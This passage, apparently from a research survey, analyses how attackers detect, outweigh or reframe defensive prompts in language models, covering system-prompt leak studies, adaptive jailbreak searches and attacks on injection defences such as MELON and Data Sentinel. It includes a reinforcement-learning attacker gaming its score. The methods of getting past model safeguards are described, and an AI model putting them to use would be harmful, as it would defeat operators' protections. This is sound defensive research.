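Most of the tests above replayed finished prompts against defensive text that the attacker never met. Someone attacking a live service can send messages, read the replies and adjust. He may try to detect the defence, which means inferring from the answers that defensive text is present, or which text it is. He may override it by cancelling its effect. Or he may reframe his request so that the defensive text no longer seems to apply. These need different kinds of access:

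| Mechanism | Access the attacker needs | Why it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Chat access; an undefended copy of the model helps | Defensive text changes answers, and models sometimes repeat it |
| Overriding by removal | Control of the whole input | Whoever assembles the input can leave the text out |
| Overriding by outweighing | Chat access; the weights allow a faster search | The user's message affects the same next-token probabilities |
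| Reframing | Chat access | The model has to recognise that a request falls under the rule |

The simplest way to defeat a hidden defensive prompt is to leave it out. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this because they write the entire input, so a PAT prefix doesn't stop them. A remote user can't delete text that the operator's server adds after they submit a prompt, so they can only override it with input that influences the model more. Some writers call both methods "stripping", which is misleading because the second removes nothing.

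### What gives a suffix away

The clearest sign of a defensive suffix is an answer that mentions it, as models with an RPO suffix sometimes do when the request is short. This is a security problem as well as a problem for ordinary users, because an attacker can elicit such an answer with an innocent question that no operator would flag. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding the suffix only to longer messages, but the service would then behave differently above a certain length, which an attacker might also notice.

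Xiong and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8,780.94 for the RPO suffix and 56.57 for DPP's, which means that GPT-4 gave each RPO token a probability of about 1 in 8,781 on average, and each DPP token about 1 in 57. A remote user never sees the input, so he can use this difference only if part of the suffix appears in an answer. Two consecutive tokens of the RPO suffix have a joint probability of roughly 1 in 77 million, compared with 1 in 3,200 for DPP, so a small fragment of RPO is easy to recognise, while a fragment of DPP could come from almost any polite prompt.

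Recognising a fragment is especially useful to an attacker when the whole text is public. The RPO team released its suffixes for Llama-2 and Starling on GitHub, and Xiong and colleagues print their final DPP suffixes in an appendix. An operator who copies a published suffix can hide the fact that he is using it, but not its text.

### How often system prompts leak

Attackers can also ask for the hidden text. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe. They sent every adversarial query ten times. When they could not get a developer to confirm a leak, they counted it only if at least seven of the ten answers agreed in meaning and two researchers independently accepted it. In all, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications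 leaked their system prompts, with rates between 81.0% and 93.5% on each platform. Some of the unconfirmed leaks may be false, because a model could generate the same plausible but incorrect prompt seven times.

About 52% of the leaking applications had instructions against disclosure in their prompts. Yang, Zeng and colleagues conclude that such instructions offer limited protection. They don't give the share among the applications that kept their prompts secret, which one would need for a proper comparison, but the totals set a limit. Suppose that all 136 of the applications that did not leak had such instructions. The leak rate among applications with instructions would then be

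$$\frac{0.52 \times 1064}{0.52 \times 1064 + 136} \approx 0.80$$

So even on the assumption most favourable to the instructions, four in five of the applications that used them leaked anyway.

Only 0.8% of the leaking applications, about nine, exposed rules for defending the underlying model against jailbreaks and injections. The number is probably small because few developers write such rules into an application's prompt. Nothing suggests that these rules are harder to extract than other text.

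*Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) cites a study by Ogundoyin and colleagues, which found that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable to system-prompt extraction. *Just Ask* (2026) used automated agents to extract system prompts and concluded that current technology cannot keep them secret.

These rates are better evidence about handwritten reminders than about optimised strings. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) counts an answer as a leak if it reproduces the hidden instructions word for word, nearly so, or only in meaning. A paraphrase gives an attacker everything important about Self-Reminder, but an RPO suffix has no meaning to paraphrase, so an attacker who wants to optimise against it needs the exact tokens. The applications in these studies had ordinary system prompts, so the studies did not measure how readily a model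 repeats twenty tokens of gibberish placed after the user's message. Even an attacker who has extracted the defensive prompt still has to get past it to jailbreak the model.

### Inferring a defence from ordinary answers

A model that refuses to reveal its prompt can still leak information about it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), eight models each received a secret number and refused all 160 direct requests for it. Some denied having a secret, but others acknowledged having confidential instructions, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to know whether any exist. Statistical decoders also measured leakage of the number in the models' other output.

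In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second model then read two stories and had to say which writer had been given a secret, where guessing would be right half the time. The second model was right for 80% of the pairs by Claude Opus 4.6, 74% by Sonnet 4.6, and about 70% by Llama 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. It was right for only 42% of the pairs by GPT-5.4, so the secret affected those stories too, but in a way that misled the second model. None of the stories contained the secret word.

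When told to avoid every association with the secret word, most models steered their stories conspicuously away from it, so the stories still weren't neutral. One model hiding "patience" wrote about a man smashing plates. Short jokes showed no trace of the word, because several models told the same stock joke whatever the word was.

A defensive prompt could be harder to detect than a secret word because it has no obvious theme that would show up in a story, but it could also be easier because it is meant to change the model's behaviour. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) reports research finding that safety prompts shift a model's internal representations of all queries in a similar direction, towards refusal. If harmless queries shift too, the model should refuse borderline ones more often than it would without the prompt.

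How many questions an attacker needs depends on the size of that change. Suppose that a model refuses a share $p_0$ of some borderline questions without the defence and $p_1$ with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, he needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

questions to each version. If the defence raises refusals from 10% to 30%, that is about 60 questions. If it raises them from 10% to 12%, it is more than 3,800. A defence that barely affects harmless requests is therefore also hard to detect from them, so the harmless examples in PAT's training may help to conceal the prefix as well as preserve good answers.

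The calculation assumes that the attacker can query the same model without the defence. This is possible with an open model once the attacker knows which one the service uses. *AdaptPrint* (2026) identifies the model behind a service from its answers and reports that this works under a variety of system prompts. Even then, a difference in refusals would not prove that the service uses a defensive prompt, because an ordinary system prompt, a filter or a different version of the model could also cause it.

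Researchers have gone further with guard models, the separate classifiers that screen a system's inputs and outputs. *Peering Behind the Shield* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identifies which guard model a system uses by sending prompts that only that guard should flag. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2025) trains a copy that approximates a commercial guardrail's decisions from the answers it lets through. Guard models make their own decisions, unlike defensive prompts, and neither paper shows that an attacker could tell an RPO suffix from a PAT prefix. A search found no studies that fingerprint a defensive suffix directly.

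### Outweighing the defensive text

The operator's defensive text and a remote attacker's message both influence the model's next token, and the operator's text does not automatically have more influence. Nasr and colleagues trace the problem to the release of GPT-3.5, when developers put short settings in their prompts, for example to turn browsing off, and attackers learned to write the opposite setting.

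Yang, Zeng and colleagues looked inside models to see why instructions against disclosure fail. They studied attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token contributes when the model produces the next one. In the first part of an answer, attention moved away from the defensive instruction and towards the attacker's query. They call this attention drift. Every earlier token $i$ gets a score $s_i$ for how well it matches what the model is currently computing, and its share of attention is

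$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Because the scores are exponents, small differences between them become large differences in attention. In an invented example, a defence has 20 tokens and an attack has 200. If every token scores the same, the defence gets 9% of the attention. If each attack token scores one point higher than each defence token, the defence gets 3.5%, and if each scores two points higher, it gets 1.3%. An attacker can therefore reduce the defence's share by writing more text or text that matches better.

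Real models compute attention many times in every layer, and a token that receives little attention can still affect the output, so the drift alone does not prove why the attacks succeed. Yang, Zeng and colleagues tested their explanation by building a defence that adds a learned sequence of vectors after the defensive instruction to draw attention back to it. This defence resisted leaks about as well as the strongest existing ones and kept the applications over 33% more usable on average, which supports the explanation, at least for prompt leaking. The method requires access to the model's internals, so an operator who rents a model can't use it.

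The position of the defensive text also matters. When Xiong and colleagues optimised GCG attacks against DPP on Llama-2, the attacks succeeded 57% of the time with the defensive text before the user's message and 15% with it after. Part of the gap may be because a suffix sits between the GCG string and the answer, but the two positions also used differently optimised texts. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the opening half of Self-Reminder worked better than the closing half, so placing the text last is not always best.

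The secret also became easier to identify from every compared model's stories when Holtzman and West moved it from the system prompt to the user's message. For DeepSeek, the reader's accuracy rose from 78% to 94%. User text may have more influence on what a model writes, or models may have been trained to reveal less about system prompts. If the first explanation is right, a defence has less influence in the system prompt, where operators usually put it.

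### Requests that do not look harmful

Nearly every defensive prompt states or implies a condition, so the model must first decide whether a request meets it. An attacker who reframes a request so that it doesn't seem to meet the condition doesn't need to override the rule. DPP's suffix for Mistral is an extreme example of this weakness, because it tells the model to apologise if a query relates to "defective components".

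Let $r$ be the probability that the model recognises a harmful request as one the rule covers, and $q$ the probability that it refuses once it has. If it answers every request it fails to recognise, the attack succeeds with probability

$$1 - rq$$

Suppose a model recognises a reframed request half the time ($r = 0.5$), refuses 90% of the requests it recognises ($q = 0.9$) and complies with the rest. The attack then succeeds 55% of the time. If stronger wording made the model refuse every request it recognised, the attack would still succeed 50% of the time. Reframing lowers $r$, but repeating the rule, putting it last or writing it in capitals mostly raises $q$.

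*DoubtProbe* (2026) similarly describes many black-box jailbreaks as keeping the harmful goal in the prompt but reorganising the information that expresses it. The proposed defence simplifies the request, reconstructs it and checks whether any critical information has been lost. This addresses recognition directly but requires extra processing outside the prompt.

The successful attacks that Nasr and colleagues publish fit this description. One that beat RPO presented the request as material for a work of fiction. Another, which beat Prompt Sandwiching, presented the attacker's action as a required step in the user's task, so repeating the task did not exclude it. Many of the prompts that got past trained detectors also showed no obvious harm or intent to override anything.

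Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that succeed with these prompt defences and without them. Detecting the defence is therefore less important, because the attacker doesn't need a special kind of attack to get past it. They can start with whatever works on the undefended model and revise it when they get a refusal, as PAIR and TAP do automatically.

### How much secrecy is worth

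Mo and colleagues argue that robustness against white-box attackers is an ideal too demanding to be a practical goal. They say a defence should aim for grey-box robustness, with key elements hidden from the attacker, because developers can monitor inputs and outputs and add text to prompts. The argument has some force, since most people who try to jailbreak a commercial chatbot have never seen its defensive prompt. But the elements that Mo and colleagues would hide include the model's parameters, which are public for Vicuna and Llama-2, and the leak rates above suggest that a hidden prompt is unlikely to stay secret for long.

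Their results cannot show how much keeping the prefix secret contributes to the defence, because the attackers who had the prefix had apparently also rerun their searches on the protected model.

MELON, a defence against prompt injection in AI agents, offers a cleaner comparison. It runs the agent twice. In the first run, the agent works normally and MELON records its tool calls, such as sending an email. In the second, MELON replaces the user's task with a hidden dummy prompt only to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent repeats a call from the first run, the instruction for it must have come from the tool output, so MELON reports an injection. An attacker who doesn't know about the second run has no reason to prepare for it.

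Nasr and colleagues attacked MELON on Llama-3.3-70B using the same search method with and without knowledge of the defence. Without it, the search succeeded 76% of the time, through injections that happened to trigger the harmful action only in the normal run. With full knowledge of the paper and implementation, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it quickly found injections that told the agent to behave differently when summarising. Secrecy therefore stopped about one in five of the attacks that an informed attacker could carry out ($1 - 76/95 = 0.20$).

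This result covers one defence on one model, and it concerns prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. Knowing the exact tokens of a defensive suffix might help a GCG attacker by more than 19 points but might not help an attacker who reframes his request at all. Still, secrecy should work well for MELON because it relies on a check that the attacker doesn't expect, yet a persistent search beat it three times out of four without information about the defence.

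### Changing the defensive text

An operator who expects leaks could change the defensive prompt regularly or pick its wording at random for each message, so that a leaked prompt soon goes out of date. There is little evidence for this. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* describes an algorithm that evolves system messages to make them more diverse and harder to exploit, and one version of Self-Reminder picks from several wordings.

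The DPP results allow a rough estimate of the benefit of using both suffixes. On Llama-2, the in-context attack succeeded on 0% of requests against the first DPP suffix and AutoDAN on 10%. Against the second suffix, the rates were 17% and 1%. If an operator used each suffix for half of all messages, the in-context attack would succeed on 8.5% of requests and AutoDAN on 5.5%. The worst case would be 8.5%, compared with 10% for the first suffix alone and 17% for the second.

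That holds only for an attacker who tries once. If the service draws a new suffix for every message, an attacker who repeats the in-context attack five times has a 97% chance of meeting the weaker suffix, and his success rate returns to about 17%. Choosing one suffix per account would prevent this until he opened a second account. Rotation also doesn't stop a reframed request that works against every wording of the suffix.

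Making the suffix readable is another way to disguise it, since readable text attracts less attention than gibberish if it leaks. Zhou and colleagues suggest this to stop models commenting on the suffix, and DPP's search produces readable text by design. But an attacker can also learn from a readable rule which requests it covers. RPO's string doesn't reveal this, although an attacker who has the model's weights can optimise against either kind of suffix without understanding it.

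### Training models to rank system text first

A more ambitious defence is to train the model to prioritise system text over user text. Developers already expect this ranking, and *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* attributes successful prompt injection to models' inability to follow it perfectly. This training changes the model's weights, but it could strengthen every prompt-level defence.

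The closest evidence comes from two models trained to resist prompt injection. StruQ is trained to stay on its intended task when the data contain other instructions. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to write text for the data, and it succeeded in every case they tested. The MetaSecAlign paper reported an attack success rate of 2% on a static benchmark, which Nasr and colleagues raised to 96% using a search.

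In most attempts against these trained defences, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded by impersonating a system prompt. It had no access to the real one, but ordinary text written in the style of a system message was enough. This suggests that the models had learned to judge a passage's authority partly by its style.

Jailbreaks make the ranking of instructions harder to learn. A model reading a web page can in principle ignore every instruction on it, but a chat model has to follow most of the user's instructions and disregard only those that conflict with the operator's. Even a model that ranked the operator's and user's instructions perfectly would first have to detect a conflict between them, and a well-reframed request doesn't appear to conflict with the operator's instructions.

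## Experiments in which the attacker adapts to the defence

Researchers confidently proposed defences for image classifiers, and attackers quickly broke them, before the same happened with chatbots. The defences followed the discovery that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mistake one object for another. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences. The papers they cite for this include *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020). Xiong and colleagues cite the second for their definition of an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence.

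### How a defence can hide the gradient

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier usually computes the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the classifier's score. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to the nearest tenth before the classifier sees it. Changing a pixel from 0.42 to 0.43 has no effect, because both values become 0.4. The gradient is therefore zero, and the standard attack can't start. But the classifier is still nearly as easy to fool, because larger changes survive the rounding. For example, 0.46 becomes 0.5. The attacker can find such changes by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation, or by trying larger changes and watching the score. Testing the defence with only the standard attack would make it look much more robust than it is.

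Gradients are less reliable for text even without a defence, because a token can't change by a small amount. GCG estimates how much the attacker's loss $L$ would change if token $v$ replaced token $u$:

$$\Delta L \approx g \cdot (e_v - e_u)$$

Here $e_u$ and $e_v$ are the vectors that represent the two tokens inside the model, and $g$ is the gradient at that position. The estimate is accurate for small steps, but two tokens can be far apart, so GCG also checks exact losses. If a defensive text made the estimates useless, GCG would become a random search with a few hundred tries per step, which would be slower but could still succeed.

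A model that is almost certain to refuse does not necessarily hide the gradient. Suppose that it chooses between agreeing, with an internal score of $a$, and refusing, with a score of $b$. The probability of agreeing is $p = e^a/(e^a+e^b)$, and

$$\frac{d(-\log p)}{da} = -(1-p), \qquad \frac{dp}{da} = p(1-p)$$

If $p$ is 0.001, the slope of the logarithmic loss is −0.999, close to its steepest, while the slope of the probability itself is only 0.001. GCG uses the logarithm, so it can still identify which changes help. An attacker who sees only text has a harder task, because the model refuses nearly every prompt and the refusals may not reveal which prompt came closest to working.

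### The developers' own tests

The RPO, DPP and PAT papers all include attacks run against the defended models. The table shows selected results in per cent, alongside the rate for replayed prompts for comparison. Xiong and colleagues tested RPO as well as their own DPP, so RPO appears twice on Llama-2.

| Defence and model | Attack | No defence | Replayed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO, Llama-2-7B (RPO's developers) | GCG | 2 | 0 | 0 |
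| RPO, Vicuna-13B (RPO's developers) | GCG | 58 | 0 | 1 |
| RPO, Vicuna-13B (RPO's developers) | PAIR | 82 | 16 | 20 |
| RPO, Llama-2-7B (DPP's developers) | GCG | 55 | 19 | 92 |
| RPO, Llama-2-7B (DPP's developers) | AutoDAN (genetic) | 64 | 28 | 17 |
| DPP, Llama-2-7B | GCG | 55 | 4 | 12 |
| DPP, Mistral-7B | GCG | 99 | 2 | 39 |
| DPP, Mistral-7B | AutoDAN (genetic) | 97 | 3 | 47 |
| DPP, Mistral-7B | PAIR | 100 | 4 | 83.7 |
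| DPP, Mistral-7B | TAP | 100 | 2 | 84 |
| PAT, Vicuna-7B | GCG | 92 | 1 | 23 |
| PAT, Vicuna-7B | AutoDAN (gradient) | 72 | 5 | 37 |
| PAT, Llama-2-7B | GCG | 36 | 0 | 12 |
| PAT, Llama-2-7B | PAIR | 60 | 1 | 15 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that RPO still has the lowest attack success rate when the attacker adapts. However, their comparison favours the other defences, because most of the attacks on them were not adaptive. Zhou and colleagues considered SmoothLLM and the rephrasing defence difficult to attack directly, so they used the generic attacks, and both defences have the same rates as in the static test. They did adapt GCG to the perplexity filter by making it search for more probable text, and its success rate on Vicuna rose from 1% to 14%.

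### Why RPO scores 0% in one test and 92% in another

RPO stopped every GCG attack on Llama-2 in its developers' test and almost none in the test by Xiong and colleagues. Nasr and colleagues later attacked RPO with GCG too. The three experiments differ in several ways:

| | RPO's developers | DPP's developers | Nasr and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Not reported |
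| Requests | JailbreakBench | First 100 of AdvBench | HarmBench |
| GCG search | 500 steps, batches of 512 | 500 steps, batches of 512 | GCG as first published |
| Judge | Llama Guard | Refusal phrases | Successes checked by hand |
| Success without RPO | 2% | 55% | Not reported |
| Success with RPO | 0% | 92% | 96% |

The budget can't explain the difference between the first two results, because both used the same one. The placement of the suffix probably can't either, since Zhou and colleagues put it after the user's message as part of the system prompt, and Xiong and colleagues put it after the attack string. The two inputs may still have differed in their marker tokens.

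The two teams may have used different suffixes. Xiong and colleagues downloaded the one that the RPO team had released for Llama-2, but neither paper prints enough to show that both teams used the same one. RPO's search involves random draws, so two runs would produce different strings. If one run can produce a suffix that stops every GCG attack and another can produce one that stops 8%, operators can't rely on the method without testing the particular suffix their run produced.

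A system prompt accounts for part of the difference in the undefended rates. When Xiong and colleagues ran GCG on undefended Llama-2, it succeeded 36% of the time with a system prompt and 55% without one. They left the prompt out because 55% was close to the rate in the original GCG paper. The example prompts printed by Zhou and colleagues include a short system prompt, but 36% is still far above 2%, so the requests, the judge or some other detail of the set-up must matter as well.

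The choice of judge could account for much of the 92%. GCG searches for prompts that make the model start with an agreeing phrase. If the model agrees and then writes nonsense, a phrase-matching judge records a success, but Llama Guard should not. Zhou and colleagues saw adaptive PAIR produce agreeing answers that were harmless or irrelevant. Another possible factor is that two strings of gibberish in a row may well confuse the model more than one. RPO was the only unreadable defence in the test by Xiong and colleagues, and adaptive GCG succeeded only 12 to 21% of the time against the three readable ones. But replayed GCG strings also put gibberish next to the RPO suffix, and the same kind of judge counted only 19% of those as successes. So most of the 92% depends on the search, whether the prompts it found produced harmful answers or only agreeable nonsense.

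It is still odd that the attack succeeded more often with the defence than without it. With 100 requests in each condition, the standard error of the difference is about 6 percentage points, so chance can't explain a gap of 37 points. The suffix may have made Llama-2 easier to attack, since unusual tokens can weaken a refusal as well as strengthen it. Or it may have produced more nonsense that the judge counted as successes by mistake. Someone would have to read the answers to find out.

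The 0% result has a simpler problem, which is that GCG hardly worked on the undefended model. If the suffix had no effect and the true success rate stayed at 2%, the chance of seeing no success in 100 independent requests would be

$$0.98^{100} \approx 0.13$$

A useless suffix would therefore get a perfect score about one time in eight. On Vicuna, GCG's success rate fell from 58% to 1%, which is much better evidence that RPO can interfere with GCG. But GCG prompts replayed from HarmBench still succeeded 18% of the time on Vicuna with RPO, so the adaptive attack on JailbreakBench was weaker than a static attack on another benchmark.

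Nasr and colleagues attacked RPO with GCG, which uses gradients, and with a reinforcement-learning attack, which doesn't. GCG succeeded 96% of the time and the reinforcement-learning attack 98%. RPO finds its suffix with the same kind of token search that GCG uses, and that search could settle on tokens that mislead GCG's gradient estimates. If it had, the reinforcement-learning attack should have done much better than GCG, so there is no sign that RPO hid the gradient from GCG in their experiment.

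### When adapting makes an attack worse

When Xiong and colleagues replayed old prompts against RPO, the genetic AutoDAN succeeded on 28% of requests, but it succeeded on only 17% when they ran the search against the defended model. The success rate of the in-context attack, ICA, also fell, from 42% to 36%. Knowing about the defence can't make an attacker worse off, because he can always send the old prompts.

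To put this more precisely, let $s(a,x,d)$ be 1 if attack prompt $a$ obtains a harmful answer to request $x$ under defence $d$, and 0 otherwise. The defence fails on that request if

$$\max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} s(a,x,d) = 1$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ contains everything that the attacker can write. A search tries only some of these prompts, so its success rate is a lower bound on what is possible. When the adaptive rate is lower than the static one, the search has missed prompts that the experimenters already had.

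An attacker who tried both sets of AutoDAN prompts against RPO would succeed on at least 28% of requests, and on 45% if the two sets worked on entirely different requests. The difference between the two sets' success rates, 28% and 17%, is a little under two standard errors, so part of it may be chance. AutoDAN's scores may also have guided its search less well with the suffix in place. AutoDAN scores a prompt by how probable it makes the desired answer, and the prompts that score best against the suffix may not be the ones that get a harmful answer.

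A low success rate for adaptive attacks can mean a strong defence or a weak search, and the defence's developers have little incentive to improve the search. Comparing this rate with the success rate of static attacks reveals a weak search only when the search does worse than old prompts, as it did here.

### Using the defence's own words

Some adaptive attacks need no search. Xiong and colleagues adapted ICA by attaching the defensive text to every example request as well as to the real one, so the examples show a model complying despite the safety instruction.

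On Llama-2, this raised ICA's success against Goal Prioritization from 2% to 66%, close to the 69% it achieved with no defence. Its success rose less against Self-Reminder (from 29% to 41%) and DPP (from 0% to 16%). On Mistral, Goal Prioritization failed on 96% of requests, but DPP failed on none. DPP may have done better there because its Mistral suffix specifies a particular opening phrase, which may be harder to override with examples than a general ranking of safety over helpfulness, but nobody has tested this explanation.

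In another experiment, which they also call an adaptive attack, Xiong and colleagues told the model to ignore the defensive instructions and used plain harmful requests with no other jailbreak. This worked on 1% of requests with DPP on Mistral and on none with any defence on Llama-2. DPP's adaptive attack success rate on Mistral is therefore either 1% or 84%, depending on whether the attacker sends one fixed instruction or revises his prompts when they fail.

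### DPP against attacks that learn from refusals

The 84% comes from TAP, which succeeded 2% of the time when its prompts were replayed. PAIR's success rate rose almost as much, from 4% to 83.7%. (The experiment used 50 requests, but 83.7% matches 41 out of 49, so one request probably dropped out. The gap between 83.7% and 84% is not meaningful.) Both attacks always succeeded on undefended Mistral, so DPP stopped about one in six adaptive attacks.

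Neither attack used many prompts, and both needed only text answers from the target. PAIR had five parallel attempts with five rounds each, or 25 prompts per request. TAP could write up to 20 prompts in each of five rounds, so it sent at most about 100 per request.

The other defences did even worse on Mistral. PAIR and TAP succeeded on every request against Self-Reminder, Goal Prioritization and a default safety prompt. Xiong and colleagues can fairly say that DPP was the most robust of the four on average, since its mean success rate for adaptive attacks was 47%, compared with 63% for Goal Prioritization, the next best. But an attacker who can choose between six methods will use the one that succeeds 84% of the time.

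On Llama-2, the mean success rate of adaptive attacks against DPP was only 16%, and the highest was 25%. This average excludes PAIR and TAP, the two attacks that broke DPP most often on the other model. Xiong and colleagues left them out because neither had worked well on undefended Llama-2, and instead used the Catastrophic attack, which changes the sampling settings that control how the model picks its next token. PAIR's poor results on Llama-2 depend on how it is run, since Mo and colleagues got it to succeed 60% of the time on the same undefended model.

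The 25% success rate also comes from a single suffix. The Catastrophic attack succeeded 44% of the time with a suffix that started from another prototype, and 17% with a third. A remote chat user usually can't change the sampling settings, so this attack matters mainly for operators who let customers control them.

### Before or after the user's message

The gap between DPP as a prefix and as a suffix under adaptive GCG, 57% against 15% on Llama-2, holds across all three texts in each position:

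| Position | Replayed GCG | Adaptive GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix, three runs | 5%, 17%, 16% | 58%, 54%, 59% |
| Suffix, three runs | 4%, 5%, 8% | 12%, 19%, 15% |

GCG's success rate without a defence was 55%, so the prefixes gave no measurable protection once the attacker took them into account. In the static test, however, the average success rate was 13% with prefixes and 6% with suffixes, so an operator would have thought that both were useful and that the choice between them was minor.

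One explanation is that when the defence is a prefix, the attacker's string comes after it, directly before the answer. The attacker can adjust that string until it outweighs the earlier text, as the mixture model of Wolf and colleagues would predict.

PAT complicates this explanation because it is also a prefix, yet it cut the success rate of adaptive GCG from 36% to 12% on Llama-2 and from 92% to 23% on Vicuna. The difference is probably due to training, since PAT's search included a GCG-style string that changed along with the prefix, while DPP's training apparently used only plain requests. If this is right, training against an attack can help against an attacker who adapts in the same way, even though it gave little advantage against replayed prompts. The two experiments used different judges and undefended baselines, so the comparison is only suggestive.

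### What remains of PAT's protection

Mo and colleagues gave the attacker both the model's parameters and the defence. Every attack then succeeded more often than in their static test, but less often than on the undefended model. One can express the remaining protection as the share of successful attacks that the defence removes:

$$\text{share removed} = 1 - \frac{\text{adaptive rate}}{\text{undefended rate}}$$

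| Attack | Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 75% | 67% |
| AutoDAN (gradient) | 49% | 55% |
| PAIR | 73% | 75% |
| TAP | 67% | 72% |

These are the best adaptive results any of the three teams report across a full set of attacks. PAT cut the number of successful attacks by between half and three-quarters, although its training had copied the method of only one of the four, GCG. But it still lets through 37% of AutoDAN attacks on Vicuna, and an attacker who can try all four methods would succeed at least that often. Mo and colleagues are therefore too generous in describing this as reliable robustness.

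Nasr and colleagues did not test PAT or DPP. Each defence's developers tested it against adaptive GCG, but not against the reinforcement-learning attack that beat RPO. PAT's developers ran established attacks with the defence added. The first published adaptive result for RPO on Llama-2 was also good, but tests by two other teams contradicted it.

### Stronger searches against twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues consider the field worse off than image-classifier research was a decade earlier, because developers usually test defences with generic attacks without adapting them. They attacked three defences that change the prompt, three that train the model, four filters and two that rely on a secret check.

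The automated attacks all repeat four steps: propose candidate prompts, score them, select the best and update the method for making new ones. They differ in how they make candidates. GCG uses gradients to replace tokens. The reinforcement-learning attack has a language model write prompts, then changes that model's weights to favour whatever scored well. The search attack keeps the weights fixed and has a language model rewrite promising prompts from a growing collection. The experiments also included a human contest.

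The attacks on RPO used harmful requests from HarmBench. The reinforcement-learning attacker was given the methods section of the RPO paper and ran 32 sessions of five attempts each for every request. After each attempt, it saw the target's answer and a score that combined the probability of the desired harmful text with a verdict from HarmBench's classifier. Attackers of this kind sometimes learn to exploit the score, so checking the successes by hand was essential. Against another defence, for example, the attacker learned to raise its score by repeating a string, which was not evidence that the defence had failed.

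The 98% and 96% success rates show that RPO is not robust to a determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues don't report how often the same attacks worked without RPO, so we can't tell how much it lowered these rates, if at all. The reductions can be at most 2 and 4 percentage points, because the undefended rates can't exceed 100%. Success rates this high can also hide differences in effort, since a defence could make an attack take ten times as much effort and still leave its success rate at 98%.

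#### Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching

The other two prompt-level defences come with proper baselines. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. Like Prompt Sandwiching, it defends mainly against prompt injection, so Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools such as email and the attacker hides instructions in what the tools return. With AgentDojo's ready-made attacks, success rates were as low as 1%. The search attack had up to 800 queries for each of 80 test cases. The table shows its success rate, with the median number of queries before the first success in brackets:

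| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5 Pro | 100% (13) | 99% (14) | 95% (14) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% (14) | 99% (14) | 100% (17) |
| MetaSecAlign-70B | 96% (37) | 99% (37) | 99% (37) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% (58) | 47% (73.5) | 69% (38) |

On the first three models, the defences barely changed the success rate or the number of queries. An attacker on Gemini needed a median of 13 queries without Spotlighting and 14 with it. The query count strengthens the evidence from the success rate, because it shows that the defence barely slowed the attacker down.

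On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate by 28 points, which is nearly four standard errors with 80 cases in each condition. This is an exception to the general conclusion of Nasr and colleagues, who say that attacks succeed more than 95% of the time against both defences and that prompt-level defences give no more robustness than the undefended model. They expect that a larger budget would also break GPT-5 Mini, which is plausible because they ran the search only once per case and the results varied a lot between runs. But they didn't test this, and repeated runs might also reduce the gap between the two conditions. As it stands, the result suggests that a prompt-level defence can help when the model already resists attacks fairly well.

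#### Filters and a sudden improvement

On Gemini, the search attack succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and at least 90% of the time against each of the other three filters. But PIGuard also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching left that share almost unchanged on Gemini, although Spotlighting reduced it from 57% to 39% on Llama-3.3.

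The attack on Data Sentinel, one of the defences with a secret check, shows how a short test can mislead. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text. If the model doesn't repeat the key, the defence flags the text as containing an injection. At first the reinforcement-learning attacker made simple attempts that all failed, so its scores were low. About halfway through training, it found a few prompts that partly worked and then improved them very quickly. Against other defences, its scores rose more gradually.

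While every attempt fails completely, the attacker has almost nothing to learn from, much as when a gradient is hidden. An experimenter who stopped there would report a success rate near zero. But after one partial success, the attacker knows what to improve. A low success rate is therefore much more convincing if the experimenter also shows how it changed over the course of the attack, and that the attack had stopped making progress well before the budget ran out.

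### Defences trained into the weights

Circuit Breakers, which trains the model itself to resist jailbreaks, did no better against the reinforcement-learning attack than RPO, which adds only a few dozen tokens to the prompt. The attack succeeded on 100% of HarmBench requests against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. Both rates are too close to 100% to rank the defences, but they show that changing the model's weights is not enough to stop this attack.

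MetaSecAlign can be compared in more detail because it is a trained version of Llama-3.3-70B, which Nasr and colleagues also attacked. Training cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from 35% to 5%. The search attack's success rate fell only from 100% to 96%, but its median number of queries more than doubled, from 14 to 37. Neither prompt-level defence produced an increase that large on the same base model. Adding Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching to MetaSecAlign gave no further benefit.

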